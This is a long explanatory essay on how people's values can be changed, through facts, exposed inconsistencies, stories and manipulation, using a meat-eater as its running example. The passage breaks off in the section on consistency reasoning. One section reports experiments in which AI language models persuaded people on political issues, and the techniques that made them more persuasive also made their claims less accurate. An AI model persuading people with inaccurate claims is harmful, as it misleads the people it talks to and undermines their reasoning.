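# Ways of changing another person's values: facts, inconsistencies, imagination and manipulation

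## What values are and what counts as changing them

A person's values are the lasting concerns that guide what they favour, choose and approve of across many situations. For many people, these include honesty, comfort, family loyalty and the welfare of strangers. Parents, preachers, advertisers, novelists and friends all try to change other people's values. Some correct a factual mistake or point out that two of a person's commitments conflict. Others offer someone to admire or a story to become absorbed in. Others manipulate, which roughly means getting their way by trickery, pressure or bypassing the person's reasoning. Psychologists have tested many of these methods, and philosophers disagree about which can change a person's deepest commitments and which are fair to use.

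Take a person who thinks nothing of eating factory-farmed meat. Perhaps she has no idea how the chickens live. Perhaps she knows perfectly well and doesn't mind. Or perhaps she minds a great deal about animals, has just paid for her dog's hip operation, and has simply never thought about the dog and the pig at the same time. A friend who wanted to change her would have a different job on his hands in each case. (A friend who wanted to talk a vegetarian into eating meat would have the same jobs in reverse. How the methods work does not depend on who is right.)

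### Values, attitudes and what lies under them

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. The definition comes from *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter from the early 2000s for the European Social Survey. An attitude is narrower, since it means being for or against a particular thing, such as a policy, a group or a practice. Most attitudes draw on several values. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve a person's concern for tradition and security at the expense of their taste for pleasure and novelty.

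So a changed attitude is weak evidence of a changed value. If the meat-eater goes off chicken, she may have come to care about chickens, or she may have read something about salmonella. Schwartz (2022) writes in *Understanding values* that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when a choice brings two values into conflict. Choosing an ordinary chicken dinner involves no such conflict, so she may not know which values supported her attitude.

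Values can also depend on other values. Suppose she buys the cheapest meat because she wants to save money, and wants to save money because she wants her children to be secure. Their security is an ultimate value if she wants it for its own sake, and not because it leads to or is an instance of something else she values. Her thrift is a derived value because it comes from her ultimate values together with her beliefs about the facts, so she would probably lose it if she won the lottery.

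### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

In *Facts and Values* (1963), the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged. They disagree in attitude when one is for something, the other is against it or less in favour of it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. Stevenson's "attitude" covers any disposition to be for or against something, so it includes values. Two people who both oppose a tax may argue about whether most voters will support it, and they then disagree only in belief, even though the belief is about voters' attitudes.

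His main example is a dispute over wages. A union's representative says that the workers ought to get more, and the company's representative denies it. They disagree in attitude, since one favors higher wages and the other opposes them. They probably also disagree in belief, for example about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company could pay and still make a profit.

Stevenson argues that the disagreement in attitude dominates because it determines which facts are relevant and when the argument is over. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude now. If the company agrees to higher wages but still disputes the figures on living costs, the union will happily drop the figures. But if the two sides agree on every fact raised and the company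 still refuses, neither will consider the argument over. They may look for more facts, play on each other's emotions, go to arbitration or give up on a peaceful settlement.

Stevenson says it is logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, make no errors of reasoning and still disagree in attitude, because temperament, early training or social position might make their attitudes differ. He declines to say how likely this is, but people often cite him for the stronger claim that moral disputes do come down to brute differences of attitude.

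Many philosophers would describe such disputes differently. If Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, then on one common view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, they hold incompatible beliefs, just as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. On Stevenson's view, the conflict lies in their attitudes towards eating meat. Choosing between these views requires deciding what a moral judgment is. But people on either side can accept that being for or against something is different from believing a fact about it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains how he told the two apart. A chess expert who opens weakly against a novice may believe that the move is strong, or he may want to be kind. Either his beliefs or his wish to win can change while the other stays the same, and his play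 can change as a result.

### Wei Dai's formula

In August 2000 the economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Do we differ more on values or facts?*, told a mailing list concerned with future technology that there is little left to say to opponents once it turns out that they want different things. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2000), in *how to change values*, replied that there is more to say than that, because most of what people call their values comes from a smaller set of fundamental values plus beliefs about facts. Convince a theist that there are no gods, and a number of the theist's values will probably change too. Dai then wrote down how this might work. The worth to a person of a statement *s* being true is

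$$V(s)=\sum_x U(x)\,P(x\mid K \text{ and } s)$$

Here *x* is a complete way the world might be, and the sum runs over all such worlds. *U* stands for the person's ultimate values, and *U*(*x*) is a number for how desirable the world *x* is. *P* stands for their prior probabilities, meaning how likely they would think each world before any experience. *K* is everything they have experienced. *P*(*x* | *K* and *s*) is then the probability that the world is *x*, given that experience and supposing that *s* is true. The value of *s* is the sum of each world's desirability multiplied by this probability. The total means little by itself, but the person wants *s* if it is higher than the total for *s* being false.

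Suppose that an enjoyable chicken dinner is worth +2 to the meat-eater, a bird's miserable life on her account is worth −10, and a bean stew is worth 0. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that farmed chickens suffer badly, so the chicken dinner is worth 2 − (0.05 × 10) = 1.5 and she prefers it to the stew. Then she visits a farm, which adds to *K* and raises her estimate to 60 per cent. The chicken dinner is now worth 2 − (0.6 × 10) = −4, so she prefers the stew. (She switches when the probability passes 20 per cent.) Her derived value has reversed, but *U* has not changed.

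She might have a brother who counts the bird's misery as only −1. For him, the chicken would never fall below +1, even if he were certain that the bird suffered, so no number of farm visits would persuade him to give it up. He and his sister could agree on every fact about poultry and still disagree in attitude about dinner, which is the possibility Stevenson described.

The formula also allows two people with the same *U* to disagree. They may have had different experiences, or they may have started with different priors and so drawn different conclusions from the same experience. Evidence can quite easily resolve a disagreement that comes from different experiences, but one that comes from different priors may take much more evidence to resolve.

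Dai mentions another way to change someone's values, which is to show them that their derived values do not fit their ultimate values and beliefs. This sits a little awkwardly with the formula, because anyone whose wants followed it would already have the derived values that their ultimate values and beliefs imply. The method only works on people who have worked out those implications badly or not at all, which is most people.

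The formula also leaves out conflicts inside *U*. A person torn between loyalty to a friend and fairness to a stranger does not have one settled number for each world and is struggling to reach one. Nothing in the formula changes *U*, either. Samantha Atkins (2000) raised this within hours in *Re: how to change values*. She wrote that people often call a value fundamental when they merely refuse to question it, and that she had seen some people shift values that everyone took to be fundamental.

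A defender of fixed ultimate values can reply that a deeper value lies behind every apparent change. If someone loses interest in a yellow box on learning that there are no chocolates left in it, nobody thinks their values have changed in any deep way. Perhaps the man who learns to love poetry has also only discovered a new source of pleasure. The researcher Nora Ammann objects that this reply is always available and so explains nothing. "He seeks pleasure" fits the man who takes up poetry, the man who takes up jazz and the man who takes up neither. Her objection seems right. It means that anyone who says that *U* stayed fixed needs to say what was in it beforehand, specifically enough that they could have been wrong, though it doesn't prove that *U* changes.

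### Kinds of change

Ammann also distinguishes between replacing, developing and refining a value. A person replaces a value when she gives up an old one for a new one on the same matter, as when the meat-eater stops regarding farm animals as things and starts regarding them as creatures whose lives matter. She develops a value when she adds one without giving up another, as when she comes to care about animals while loving good food as much as ever. She refines a value when she makes it more detailed. For instance, she was always against cruelty but thought of it as beating an animal, and now she also counts keeping one in a cage too small to turn round in. For Ammann, a genuine change has to show in how the person reasons and acts, and it must have been possible for it to go another way, so obeying someone with a gun doesn't count.

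A value can change in weight, coverage or application. Its weight changes when, for example, animal welfare comes to outweigh convenience where it previously didn't. Its coverage changes when it applies to more individuals than before, as when kindness comes to include pigs as well as dogs. Its application changes when someone who has always thought that kindness covers pigs, but took it to forbid only kicking them, decides that it also forbids buying bacon. A change in application often requires only a new factual belief, such as one about what buying bacon leads to. A change in weight or coverage looks more like a change in *U*, although learning what pigs can feel might also change coverage.

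Psychologists' lists of values separate them partly by whom they cover. In Schwartz's list of ten broad types, benevolence is concern for the people one is in frequent contact with, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. A person can be very high on one and indifferent to the other. Concern for farm animals doesn't fit easily under either, and Daly, Schwartz and colleagues proposed animal welfare as a separate value in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*. Their three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, supported treating it as distinct. If that is correct, a campaign that made the meat-eater more humane towards people in general might not change what she eats.

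### How psychologists measure values

Most research on value change relies on questionnaires, and the form of the questionnaire affects what can show up as a change. Milton Rokeach, who did much of the early work, had people rank two sets of 18 abstract values from most to least important. Schwartz's survey has them rate each of 56 values as a guiding principle in their life, on a nine-point scale. He also designed a more concrete survey for people with little schooling. Respondents read a short portrait of someone, such as a woman who wants justice for everybody, even people she doesn't know, and tick one of six boxes to answer "How much like you is this person?"

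Ranking forces people to choose between values, but it makes change harder to study because when one value moves up the list another must move down, whether or not the person cares any less about it. Rating avoids this problem but lets people call everything important. Schwartz therefore corrects for each respondent's average rating, arguing that trade-offs between values guide behaviour. The 2025 paper *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* recommends having people compare values in pairs when nearly all of the values are popular.

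Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether it is better to have people rank their values or rate them. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, had the same people rank and rate 42 values, compared how well each set of answers predicted other things, and favoured ratings. Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016), in *Two of a kind*, think that ranking is closer to what a system of values is. But their study suggests that the choice of method matters less than the dispute implies. They questioned people twice, two months apart, using every combination of the two methods, and a large share of respondents showed similar priorities with either method. They asked only about what people value in a job, where the choices are probably more familiar than a choice between equality and freedom.

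Two other problems matter more when judging claims that somebody's values changed. First, scores are noisy. When students filled in the portrait questionnaire twice, six weeks apart, with nobody trying to change their values, the correlations between their two scores ranged from .62 to .82 depending on the value. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group before it can attribute a shift to a method. Second, the wording of a question can make answers reflect people's circumstances. Schwartz cites research on a popular four-item scale of "materialist" values in which replacing an item about rising prices with one about jobs substantially changed how many people counted as materialists.

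The other problem is that none of these questionnaires separates ultimate values from derived ones. If a respondent's score for protecting the environment goes up, she may have come to care about nature for its own sake, or she may have learned that pollution affects her children's drinking water.

### Automatic and effortful change

In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, the psychologists Bardi and Goodwin offer a model of how the scores change. They observe that people seldom think about their values, and so seldom challenge them. In their model, values stay the same until something in the person's surroundings disturbs them. On the automatic route, a cue brings a value to mind with the person barely noticing, and the value influences how they interpret the situation. On the effortful route, the person consciously thinks about a value and reconsiders how much it matters. The weakness of the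 effortful route is that people can resist when they see that someone is challenging their values.

Bardi and Goodwin list five things that set off change and assign each to a route.

| Facilitator | What happens | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | A cue activates a value in memory | Automatic |
| Adaptation | A new country, job or child rewards some values and frustrates others | Both |
| Identification | A person joins a group and takes on its values | Both |
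| Consistency maintenance | A person notices a clash among their values, their conduct and their picture of themselves | Both |
| Direct persuasion | Someone argues openly for a value | Effortful |

The evidence varies from row to row. For adaptation, Bardi and Goodwin cite a ten-year study in which employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work came to value self-direction more. For priming, they cite a study in which Hong Kong managers who answered in English gave more weight to individualistic values than those who answered in Chinese. That study compared different people, so it did not show anyone's values changing. Bardi and Goodwin doubt that direct persuasion accounts for most value change, since people resist attacks on values even more than attacks on attitudes.

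They define value change as any change in a rating or ranking, however brief, and argue that at the moment of answering the value really does matter more to the person. On the definition of a value as a lasting concern, this is too generous. A shift that disappears by supper is a change in what came to mind. Their account of how a brief shift becomes a lasting one is more useful: the same cue or the same challenge has to come back repeatedly, as a new language does for an immigrant, although one long and searching conversation may occasionally be enough. (How stable values are over the years is a separate empirical question.)

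Changing some values can also change related ones. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues found in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* that when they made one set of values more important to people, compatible values they hadn't mentioned also became more important, opposing values became less important, and unrelated values didn't change. Someone who gets the meat-eater to care more about equality may also make her care less about wealth without mentioning it.

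### Where each method acts

In Dai's terms, correcting a factual belief adds to *K*. This can overturn any number of derived values, but it doesn't work on someone like the meat-eater's brother. Exposing an inconsistency can reveal that a derived value conflicts with the ultimate values behind it, in which case the person only has to derive it again. But when the conflict is between two ultimate values, or between two judgments about similar cases, such as the dog and the pig, the person must decide which one gives way. Consistency alone doesn't settle that choice, since the meat-eater could also resolve her conflict by caring less about the dog.

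Admiration and stories are the main candidates for changing *U* directly. Someone who admires a gentle, scrupulous aunt may come to want to be like her without learning any new facts about farming. But such cases are hard to classify, because *K* includes all of a person's experience, and a novel set in a slaughterhouse also informs readers about slaughterhouses. A fair test would compare readers of the novel with readers of a dull report containing the same facts. Only a larger effect on the novel's readers would suggest that the story did more than inform them.

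Manipulation can act through different parts of the formula. A manipulator can give someone false evidence, invent a conflict, or repeatedly associate a thing with disgust until the person opposes it. A forged video of a farm changes *K* just as a genuine one does, and if the viewer believes it, the sum is the same.

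## Correcting factual beliefs

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that a passion, his word for any desire, aversion or emotion, can be unreasonable in only two ways. It can rest on a false belief that something exists, or it can lead a person to choose means that won't get her what she wants. In his example, someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent will stop longing for it once a friend convinces him that it doesn't.

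The meat-eater could make either mistake. She may favour a brand of eggs because she wrongly believes the hens live in a meadow. Or she may want fewer animals to suffer for her meals and so switch from beef to chicken, without realising that the same weight of chicken takes far more animals. In both cases, learning a fact is enough to change what she wants to buy, without any change to her deeper concerns.

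Hume thought that, outside these two cases, reason could neither justify nor condemn a desire. He wrote that it would not even be contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". Philosophers still argue about that limit. But Hume also claimed that our passions yield "without any opposition" the moment we see that a supposition behind them is false, and psychologists can test this prediction about how people behave.

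### The steps between a fact and a choice

Suppose, as before, that a cheap meal is worth +2 to the meat-eater and an animal's severe suffering is worth −10. If a documentary raises her estimate of the chance of suffering from 0.1 to 0.7, the value of the purchase under Dai's formula falls from +1 to −5, and she stops buying. Her neighbour gives animal suffering no weight, so the meal is worth +2 to him however likely he thinks the suffering is.

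A documentary can change a person's mind only if they believe it, see that it bears on their choice, and connect it to something they already value.

She may not believe it. Perhaps she suspects that campaigners chose the worst farm in the country, and so raises her estimate only from 0.1 to 0.15. The purchase is then worth +0.5, so she still buys, though she likes it less than she did.

She may believe it but think it irrelevant to her. If she accepts the 0.7 but thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that her purchase affects how many birds anyone raises, the expected harm falls to 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7 and the meal's value rises to +1.3. Her friend then needs another fact, and he might point out that if the shop orders chickens ten at a time, the one purchase in ten that triggers a new order brings in ten more birds. The expected harm is then 7 again, and the purchase is worth −5. (Philosophers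 who write about vegetarianism have argued for years over whether supply chains work like this.) In Stevenson's dispute, the company's figures on wages fifty years ago failed for the same reason.

A fact may also have no bearing on anything the person values, as in the neighbour's case. Hume says that learning that one thing causes another can't concern us in the least if we are indifferent to both. But if the neighbour cares about his health, he may give up the meat when he hears that it is bad for his heart.

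All of these failures can look the same from the outside, because the person may simply shrug. A campaigner may respond with more facts, which is reasonable with someone who doubts the evidence but a waste of time with the neighbour.

One way to study the later steps is to ask people to suppose that a fact is true, without trying to convince them of it. In *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991), the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb interviewed young people about acts such as a father spanking his child. Their judgments depended partly on informational assumptions, her term for beliefs about the facts, such as whether children learn anything from a spanking. When she asked them to suppose that the facts were otherwise, their judgments generally changed to match. So two people can disagree about spanking while sharing a concern for the child, and evidence could in principle settle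 such a dispute. But people may be willing to suppose something in an interview that they would not accept in a real disagreement.

Facts also work better on some of a person's reasons than on others. In *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019) gave some of their 405 participants statistics against common reasons for supporting the death penalty, such as that 88 per cent of a group of experts rejected the idea that it deters murder. The others read arguments that the same reasons clashed with things they already believed. Those who read the statistics ended up less favourable to the death penalty than those who read the arguments, and the difference was clearer on deterrence and cost than on retribution. Hume would expect roughly this, since a figure about deterrence is irrelevant to the belief that murderers deserve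 to die. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it doesn't show how much either approach changes attitudes compared with no argument at all.

### Beliefs about immigrants

Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants there are, and those with more accurate estimates tend to be friendlier to immigration. The overestimates may cause hostility to immigration, in which case correcting them could reduce it.

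Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, ran seven survey experiments over 11 years. Telling people the correct number of immigrants lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes toward immigration.

Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) describe four of the surveys in a draft with the same title, and the results show how easily a single experiment could have misled readers. Some respondents only guessed how many of every hundred US residents were born abroad, while others read the Census Bureau's estimate of about 12. All of them then said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot). In 2006, people who guessed and then read the correction averaged 3.74, against 3.51 for those who only guessed, which suggested that correcting people made them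 favour more restriction. In 2008, people who only read the figure averaged 3.53, against 3.83 for the guessers, which suggested the opposite. Two parallel surveys in 2010, with 957 and 906 respondents, found a shift of 0.23 towards restriction and a shift of 0.04. Pooling them gave 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, which is consistent with no effect.

The correction also worked no better on the people who were most wrong. A separate group of 470 people guessed the share of unauthorized immigrants, and their average answer was 21 per cent, about seven times the best estimate. Correcting their guesses did not change their policy views.

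Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, got a more encouraging result. They ran two experiments, with 1,193 and 802 people in the United States. Everyone estimated the immigrant share of the population, the undocumented share, and the percentages of immigrants who were unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. Half then saw the correct answers next to their own. In the larger experiment, people guessed on average that about 24 per cent of immigrants were unemployed, when the true figure was about 6 per cent.

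People who saw the answers thought better of immigrants on crime, work and language. They were also more likely to say that immigrants had brought the country more advantages than disadvantages, by 0.14 standard deviations in the larger experiment. This is a small shift relative to how widely people's answers spread, which is what a standard deviation measures. But average views on immigration policy, measured by a combined index, barely changed in either experiment. The change came from people who had started out less favourable. Republicans' policy views became more favourable by about 0.15 standard deviations, while Democrats' did not become more favourable at all.

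Four weeks later, 88 per cent of the smaller experiment's participants came back. They remembered the figures fairly well. The effect on their beliefs about immigrants had shrunk from 0.37 to 0.21 standard deviations, but the small effect on policy views remained.

Grigorieff and colleagues think that one team found little effect and the other found some because they gave people different facts. The earlier corrections concerned only how many immigrants there were. Someone who worries about crime or unemployment may not much care whether the number is 12 in a hundred or 30, but a figure about prison or jobs is directly relevant to that worry. To check, they analysed a survey experiment in the United States and a dozen other countries that had told people only the size of the immigrant population. These people became less likely to say that there were too many immigrants, but they were no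 less worried about immigration and their policy preferences did not change.

The explanation is plausible but not well established. In the two main experiments, everyone who saw any corrections saw all five together, so nobody knows which ones had an effect. The results also differ less than they first appear to, because neither team found much effect on the average person's policy views. And Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected beliefs about a characteristic, Mexican immigrants' use of welfare, and still found a muted effect. They suggest this is due to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, and to shifting goalposts. For example, a man who opposes immigration because of welfare costs might learn that those costs are lower than he thought, then object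 to its effect on wages instead.

Grigorieff and colleagues found no sign of motivated reasoning, since the people with the most political reason to resist the figures changed their views the most. Correcting five beliefs together may leave people fewer other grounds for keeping their view, though no one has tested this directly. Another option is to choose facts on which people have no entrenched opinion. *Immigration is difficult* reports that most Americans know little about the immigration process, and that explaining how hard it is to come legally shows more promise than challenging sceptics about immigrants' numbers or effects.

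Hume's fruit-lover stopped wanting the fruit as soon as he learned he was wrong about its taste, because his desire depended on that belief alone. Few political attitudes depend on a single belief. When a correction changes someone's belief but not their attitude, the most likely explanation is often that the attitude never depended on that belief.

### Many facts in one conversation

If one figure usually doesn't address what an attitude depends on, a long conversation that covers many figures should do better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 AI language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers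 compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies for each conversation, including telling stories, appealing to the person's own moral outlook, and supplying facts and evidence. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to people's own morality was less effective than this general instruction. Tailoring the message with information about the person added less than one point.

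Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many checkable claims the models made. One of the most persuasive models made over 25 per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But this correlation is based on a handful of strategies and has a wide margin of error, so it doesn't show that the claims themselves persuaded people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Restricting how much the AI could write eliminated its advantage over expert human persuaders. The number of checkable claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive.

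Unfortunately, a checkable claim needn't be true. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods which made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. By Hume's standard, a person who changes her mind because of a false statistic has acquired an unreasonable passion, so a method that looks like correction can produce exactly what correction is supposed to remove. (Even true facts can mislead if the speaker picks them carefully enough, which is a matter for the discussion of manipulation.)

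A month after conversations with one of the models, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect on people's attitudes to particular policies remained. The experiments didn't measure whether anyone's values had changed.

### When values shape factual beliefs

Dai's formula keeps a person's ultimate values and her probabilities apart, and so does Hume. In real people they leak into each other.

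*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes experiments that Liu and Ditto published in 2013. They asked more than 1,500 people about four contested issues, including the death penalty and harsh interrogation. For each issue, people said how wrong the practice was regardless of its consequences, and then what they thought those consequences were. Someone could think that the death penalty prevents murders but is still wrong, yet few people saw any such conflict. The more immoral they thought a practice was, the fewer benefits and the more harm they expected from it. The same pattern appeared for vegetarianism.

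To rule out the possibility that these people thought the death penalty wrong simply because they thought it useless, Liu and Ditto had participants read an essay arguing that it was either inherently right or inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned costs or benefits, but readers of the essay against the death penalty came to think that it was more immoral, executed more innocent people and prevented less crime. Readers of the essay in favour changed both their moral and factual beliefs in the opposite direction.

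Memory may explain part of this, because thinking of a practice as wrong could make its bad effects easier to recall. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) tested whether merely thinking about one's values, without writing an essay, affects factual beliefs. They asked 375 Americans how likely six factual statements were to be true. Another 385 answered the same questions after rating how far they agreed with six related moral statements. For example, the moral statement "It is wrong to eat animals" was paired with the factual statement "Animals feel less pain than humans".

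Overall, the two groups' factual beliefs hardly differed. But in the group that had thought about values first, people on the left and right were about 0.47 points apart on a five-point scale, compared with 0.27 in the other group. This result calls for some caution because the researchers hadn't specified the regression behind it in advance. The regression also pools all six topics, so it is weak evidence about animals in particular. *Causal coherence* offers some further support from two studies with 851 people, who revised their beliefs about a climate dilemma to fit the judgment they reached on it.

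If people work this way, the meat-eater's estimate of 0.1 may not come from evidence alone. She may hold it partly because she likes chicken and doesn't want to think badly of eating it. A friend who hopes to change that preference by raising her estimate would then find that the preference makes the estimate harder to raise. Even if he persuades her to raise it to 0.7, it may fall back to 0.2 within days.

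The same possibility changes how we should interpret correlations between beliefs and attitudes in surveys. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that misperceptions about the number of immigrants may be a consequence of people's attitudes. Grigorieff and colleagues conclude from experiments that misperceptions can cause attitudes. Both could easily be right, and which effect is stronger may differ from one belief to another.

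### What a fully informed person would want

Suppose the meat-eater believes every relevant fact, sees how each one bears on her choice and keeps them all in mind. Some philosophers have used this ideal case to define which desires are rational, or what is good for a person.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises, scolds or rewards her. Brandt defined a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure or be produced by it.

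Brandt wanted repetition because he thought that many desires come from associations, which can outlast the mistakes that created them. A man who grew up poor may go on craving money long after he has plenty. Telling him once how much money he has won't cure him, since he already knows, but bringing it to mind every time the craving comes might. Brandt is less optimistic than Hume, who expected a passion to yield as soon as the person saw the mistake. He is also more ambitious, because his procedure could weaken a desire for something wanted for its own sake.

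Other full-information theories concern a person's good. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's account that is what makes clear fluids good for him. What counts is what the informed person would want for his uninformed self. (The informed Lonnie might have no interest in reading a medical textbook, for example, while wanting the real one to read it at once.)

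David Velleman criticized the idea of vividness in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). The same facts can be presented in many forms, such as words, diagrams or film, and different forms may leave a person with different desires. The meat-eater could read a table of mortality rates or watch an hour of footage from inside the shed. Both could be accurate, and the standard of an "ideally vivid" presentation doesn't determine which she should choose. A more vivid presentation isn't always better either, since an hour of close-up surgery footage would put many people off operations they badly need.

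A defender of the theory can require that a desire persist under every accurate presentation of the facts, and accept that there is no answer when different presentations lead to different desires. That seems the honest reply, but it is a major concession. The meat-eater's may well be such a case.

David Sobel's objection in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) is that a person seems to need to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them properly, but some lives depend on not knowing about others. His example is an Amish woman who doesn't know what alternatives the wider society offers. Someone who had already lived in Manhattan couldn't experience her life as she does. Making the person forget each life before trying the next avoids this problem, but she must then remember them all at the end to choose, and nothing guarantees that she would weigh the memories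 fairly.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A person's character shapes what she can appreciate. To appreciate everything that both a timid life and a reckless one have to offer, she would have to change so much that she might no longer be someone whose advice her original self has reason to take. Describing this adviser as the same person with more information doesn't settle whether the original person should listen to her.

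One reply is that a person should look only for the facts that bear on the choice at hand, and stop when more would make no difference. Choosing between two dinners doesn't take acquaintance with every possible life, and people sensibly take advice from a friend who has tried both options. But it is hard to say which facts bear on a choice without already having a view about what matters. Rosati herself later proposed a different repair, which requires the informed self to give advice under conditions whose results the actual person would care about when thinking clearly in ordinary life. The adviser's authority then depends partly on the concerns of the person being advised, and not on information alone.

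None of these repairs guarantees that informed people will agree. The neighbour might go through Brandt's whole procedure, picturing the inside of the shed every evening for a month, and still feel nothing for the birds. Brandt would then have to call the neighbour's indifference rational. Anyone who still thinks the neighbour is mistaken has to identify a mistake that isn't about the facts.

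## Exposing inconsistencies

The meat-eater could know every fact about pig farming and still never have compared her own opinions with one another. If a neighbour kept his dog for months in a crate too narrow to turn round in, she would call the police. Yet she buys bacon from farms that keep sows in crates like that. A friend who points this out gets her to compare two of her own judgments, without telling her anything new about farms.

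People use the word "inconsistency" for several kinds of conflict, and some put much more pressure on a person than others.

A person's principle can conflict with their judgment about a particular case. Suppose someone believes that causing pain without a good reason is wrong, but sees nothing wrong with buying bacon. If she also accepts that producing bacon causes pain, and that a nice breakfast isn't a good enough reason for it, she has contradicted herself.

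Her verdicts about the dog and the sow conflict, but they concern different animals. They contradict each other only if she grants that the animals are alike in every way that matters morally and that like cases should be treated alike.

A person's values can conflict. For example, someone may care about animals and also be attached to the Sunday roast her grandmother taught her to cook. It is not a mistake to care about both. She has to choose between them on Sunday, but she can still value whichever she gives up.

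Her behavior can also conflict with her values. She may sincerely believe she should stop buying bacon but still buy it. A friend then doesn't need to convince her, because she already agrees with him.

### Socratic questioning

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates tries to change people's minds mostly by asking them questions. *The Socratic Elenchus* (Vlastos, 1983) breaks the method into four steps. Someone states a view, Socrates gets him to agree to further claims, Socrates shows that these claims imply the opposite of the view, and Socrates concludes that the view is false. At the start of the *Republic*, for example, Cephalus seems to think that justice is telling the truth and giving back what one owes. Socrates brings up a man who borrows weapons from a friend who later goes mad and wants them back. Cephalus agrees that returning them would be wrong, so his definition fails.

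A friend could question the meat-eater in the same way. He asks whether it is wrong to hurt an animal for no good reason, and she says that of course it is. He asks whether entertainment is a good enough reason, as it is for a man who enjoys dogfights, and she says no. She supposes that the sow suffers in its crate. She buys the bacon because it tastes nice. He then asks how enjoying a taste differs from enjoying a fight. So far he hasn't asserted anything, and she has supplied every premise herself. That may be the method's main advantage, given how strongly people resist open attacks on their values. (It isn't foolproof. Several of the people Socrates questions lose their tempers.)

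Vlastos saw a problem with the last step. Socrates has shown that the view and the further claims can't all be true, but not that the view is the false one. Plato seems to have noticed this too. In the *Gorgias*, Polus maintains that suffering injustice is worse for a person than doing it, but admits that doing it is more shameful, and Socrates uses the admission to refute him. Callicles then complains that Polus made the admission only out of embarrassment, so he rejects it and keeps the original view.

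Cephalus gave up his principle rather than his verdict, and experiments suggest that this is common. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) reports two of them. Participants tended to agree strongly that in a life-or-death situation one should always do whatever saves the most lives. They then read about killing one person and using his organs to save five patients, which an overwhelming majority judged to be wrong. Afterwards they agreed less with the principle, and the drop lasted for at least several hours.

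But most of them had probably never thought about this principle before the experimenters showed it to them, and the word "always" makes it easy to refute. Kumar and May concede in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that it may be unsurprising that reasoning can nudge support for abstract principles. Someone who has based her diet or her politics on a principle has much more to lose by dropping it. In the death-penalty experiment by Miske and colleagues, arguments that exposed a clash with people's other beliefs had less effect than statistics.

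### Treating like cases alike

Often nobody in an argument mentions a principle at all. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have developed an account of consistency reasoning, in which people revise a judgment about one case because it doesn't fit their judgment about a similar one. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, sets out their account in five steps. For the meat-eater, they might go like this:

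1. She reacts quickly and intuitively to each case. Crating a dog appals her, and bacon doesn't bother her.
2. Thinking more slowly, she notices that the cases look alike although her reactions differ. She wonders whether the difference is that dogs are intelligent, and checks how she feels about that. Crating an unusually stupid dog seems just as bad, so intelligence doesn't help her (and pigs are no less intelligent than dogs anyway).
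3. With no difference to fall back on, she feels the inconsistency as unpleasant and wants to resolve it.
4. She may revise whichever judgment she finds less tenable, which ends the process. Or she may propose another difference, for example that farmers breed pigs to be eaten.
5. Her friend then describes a farm that breeds dogs to be eaten. She reacts to this new case, and the process starts again.

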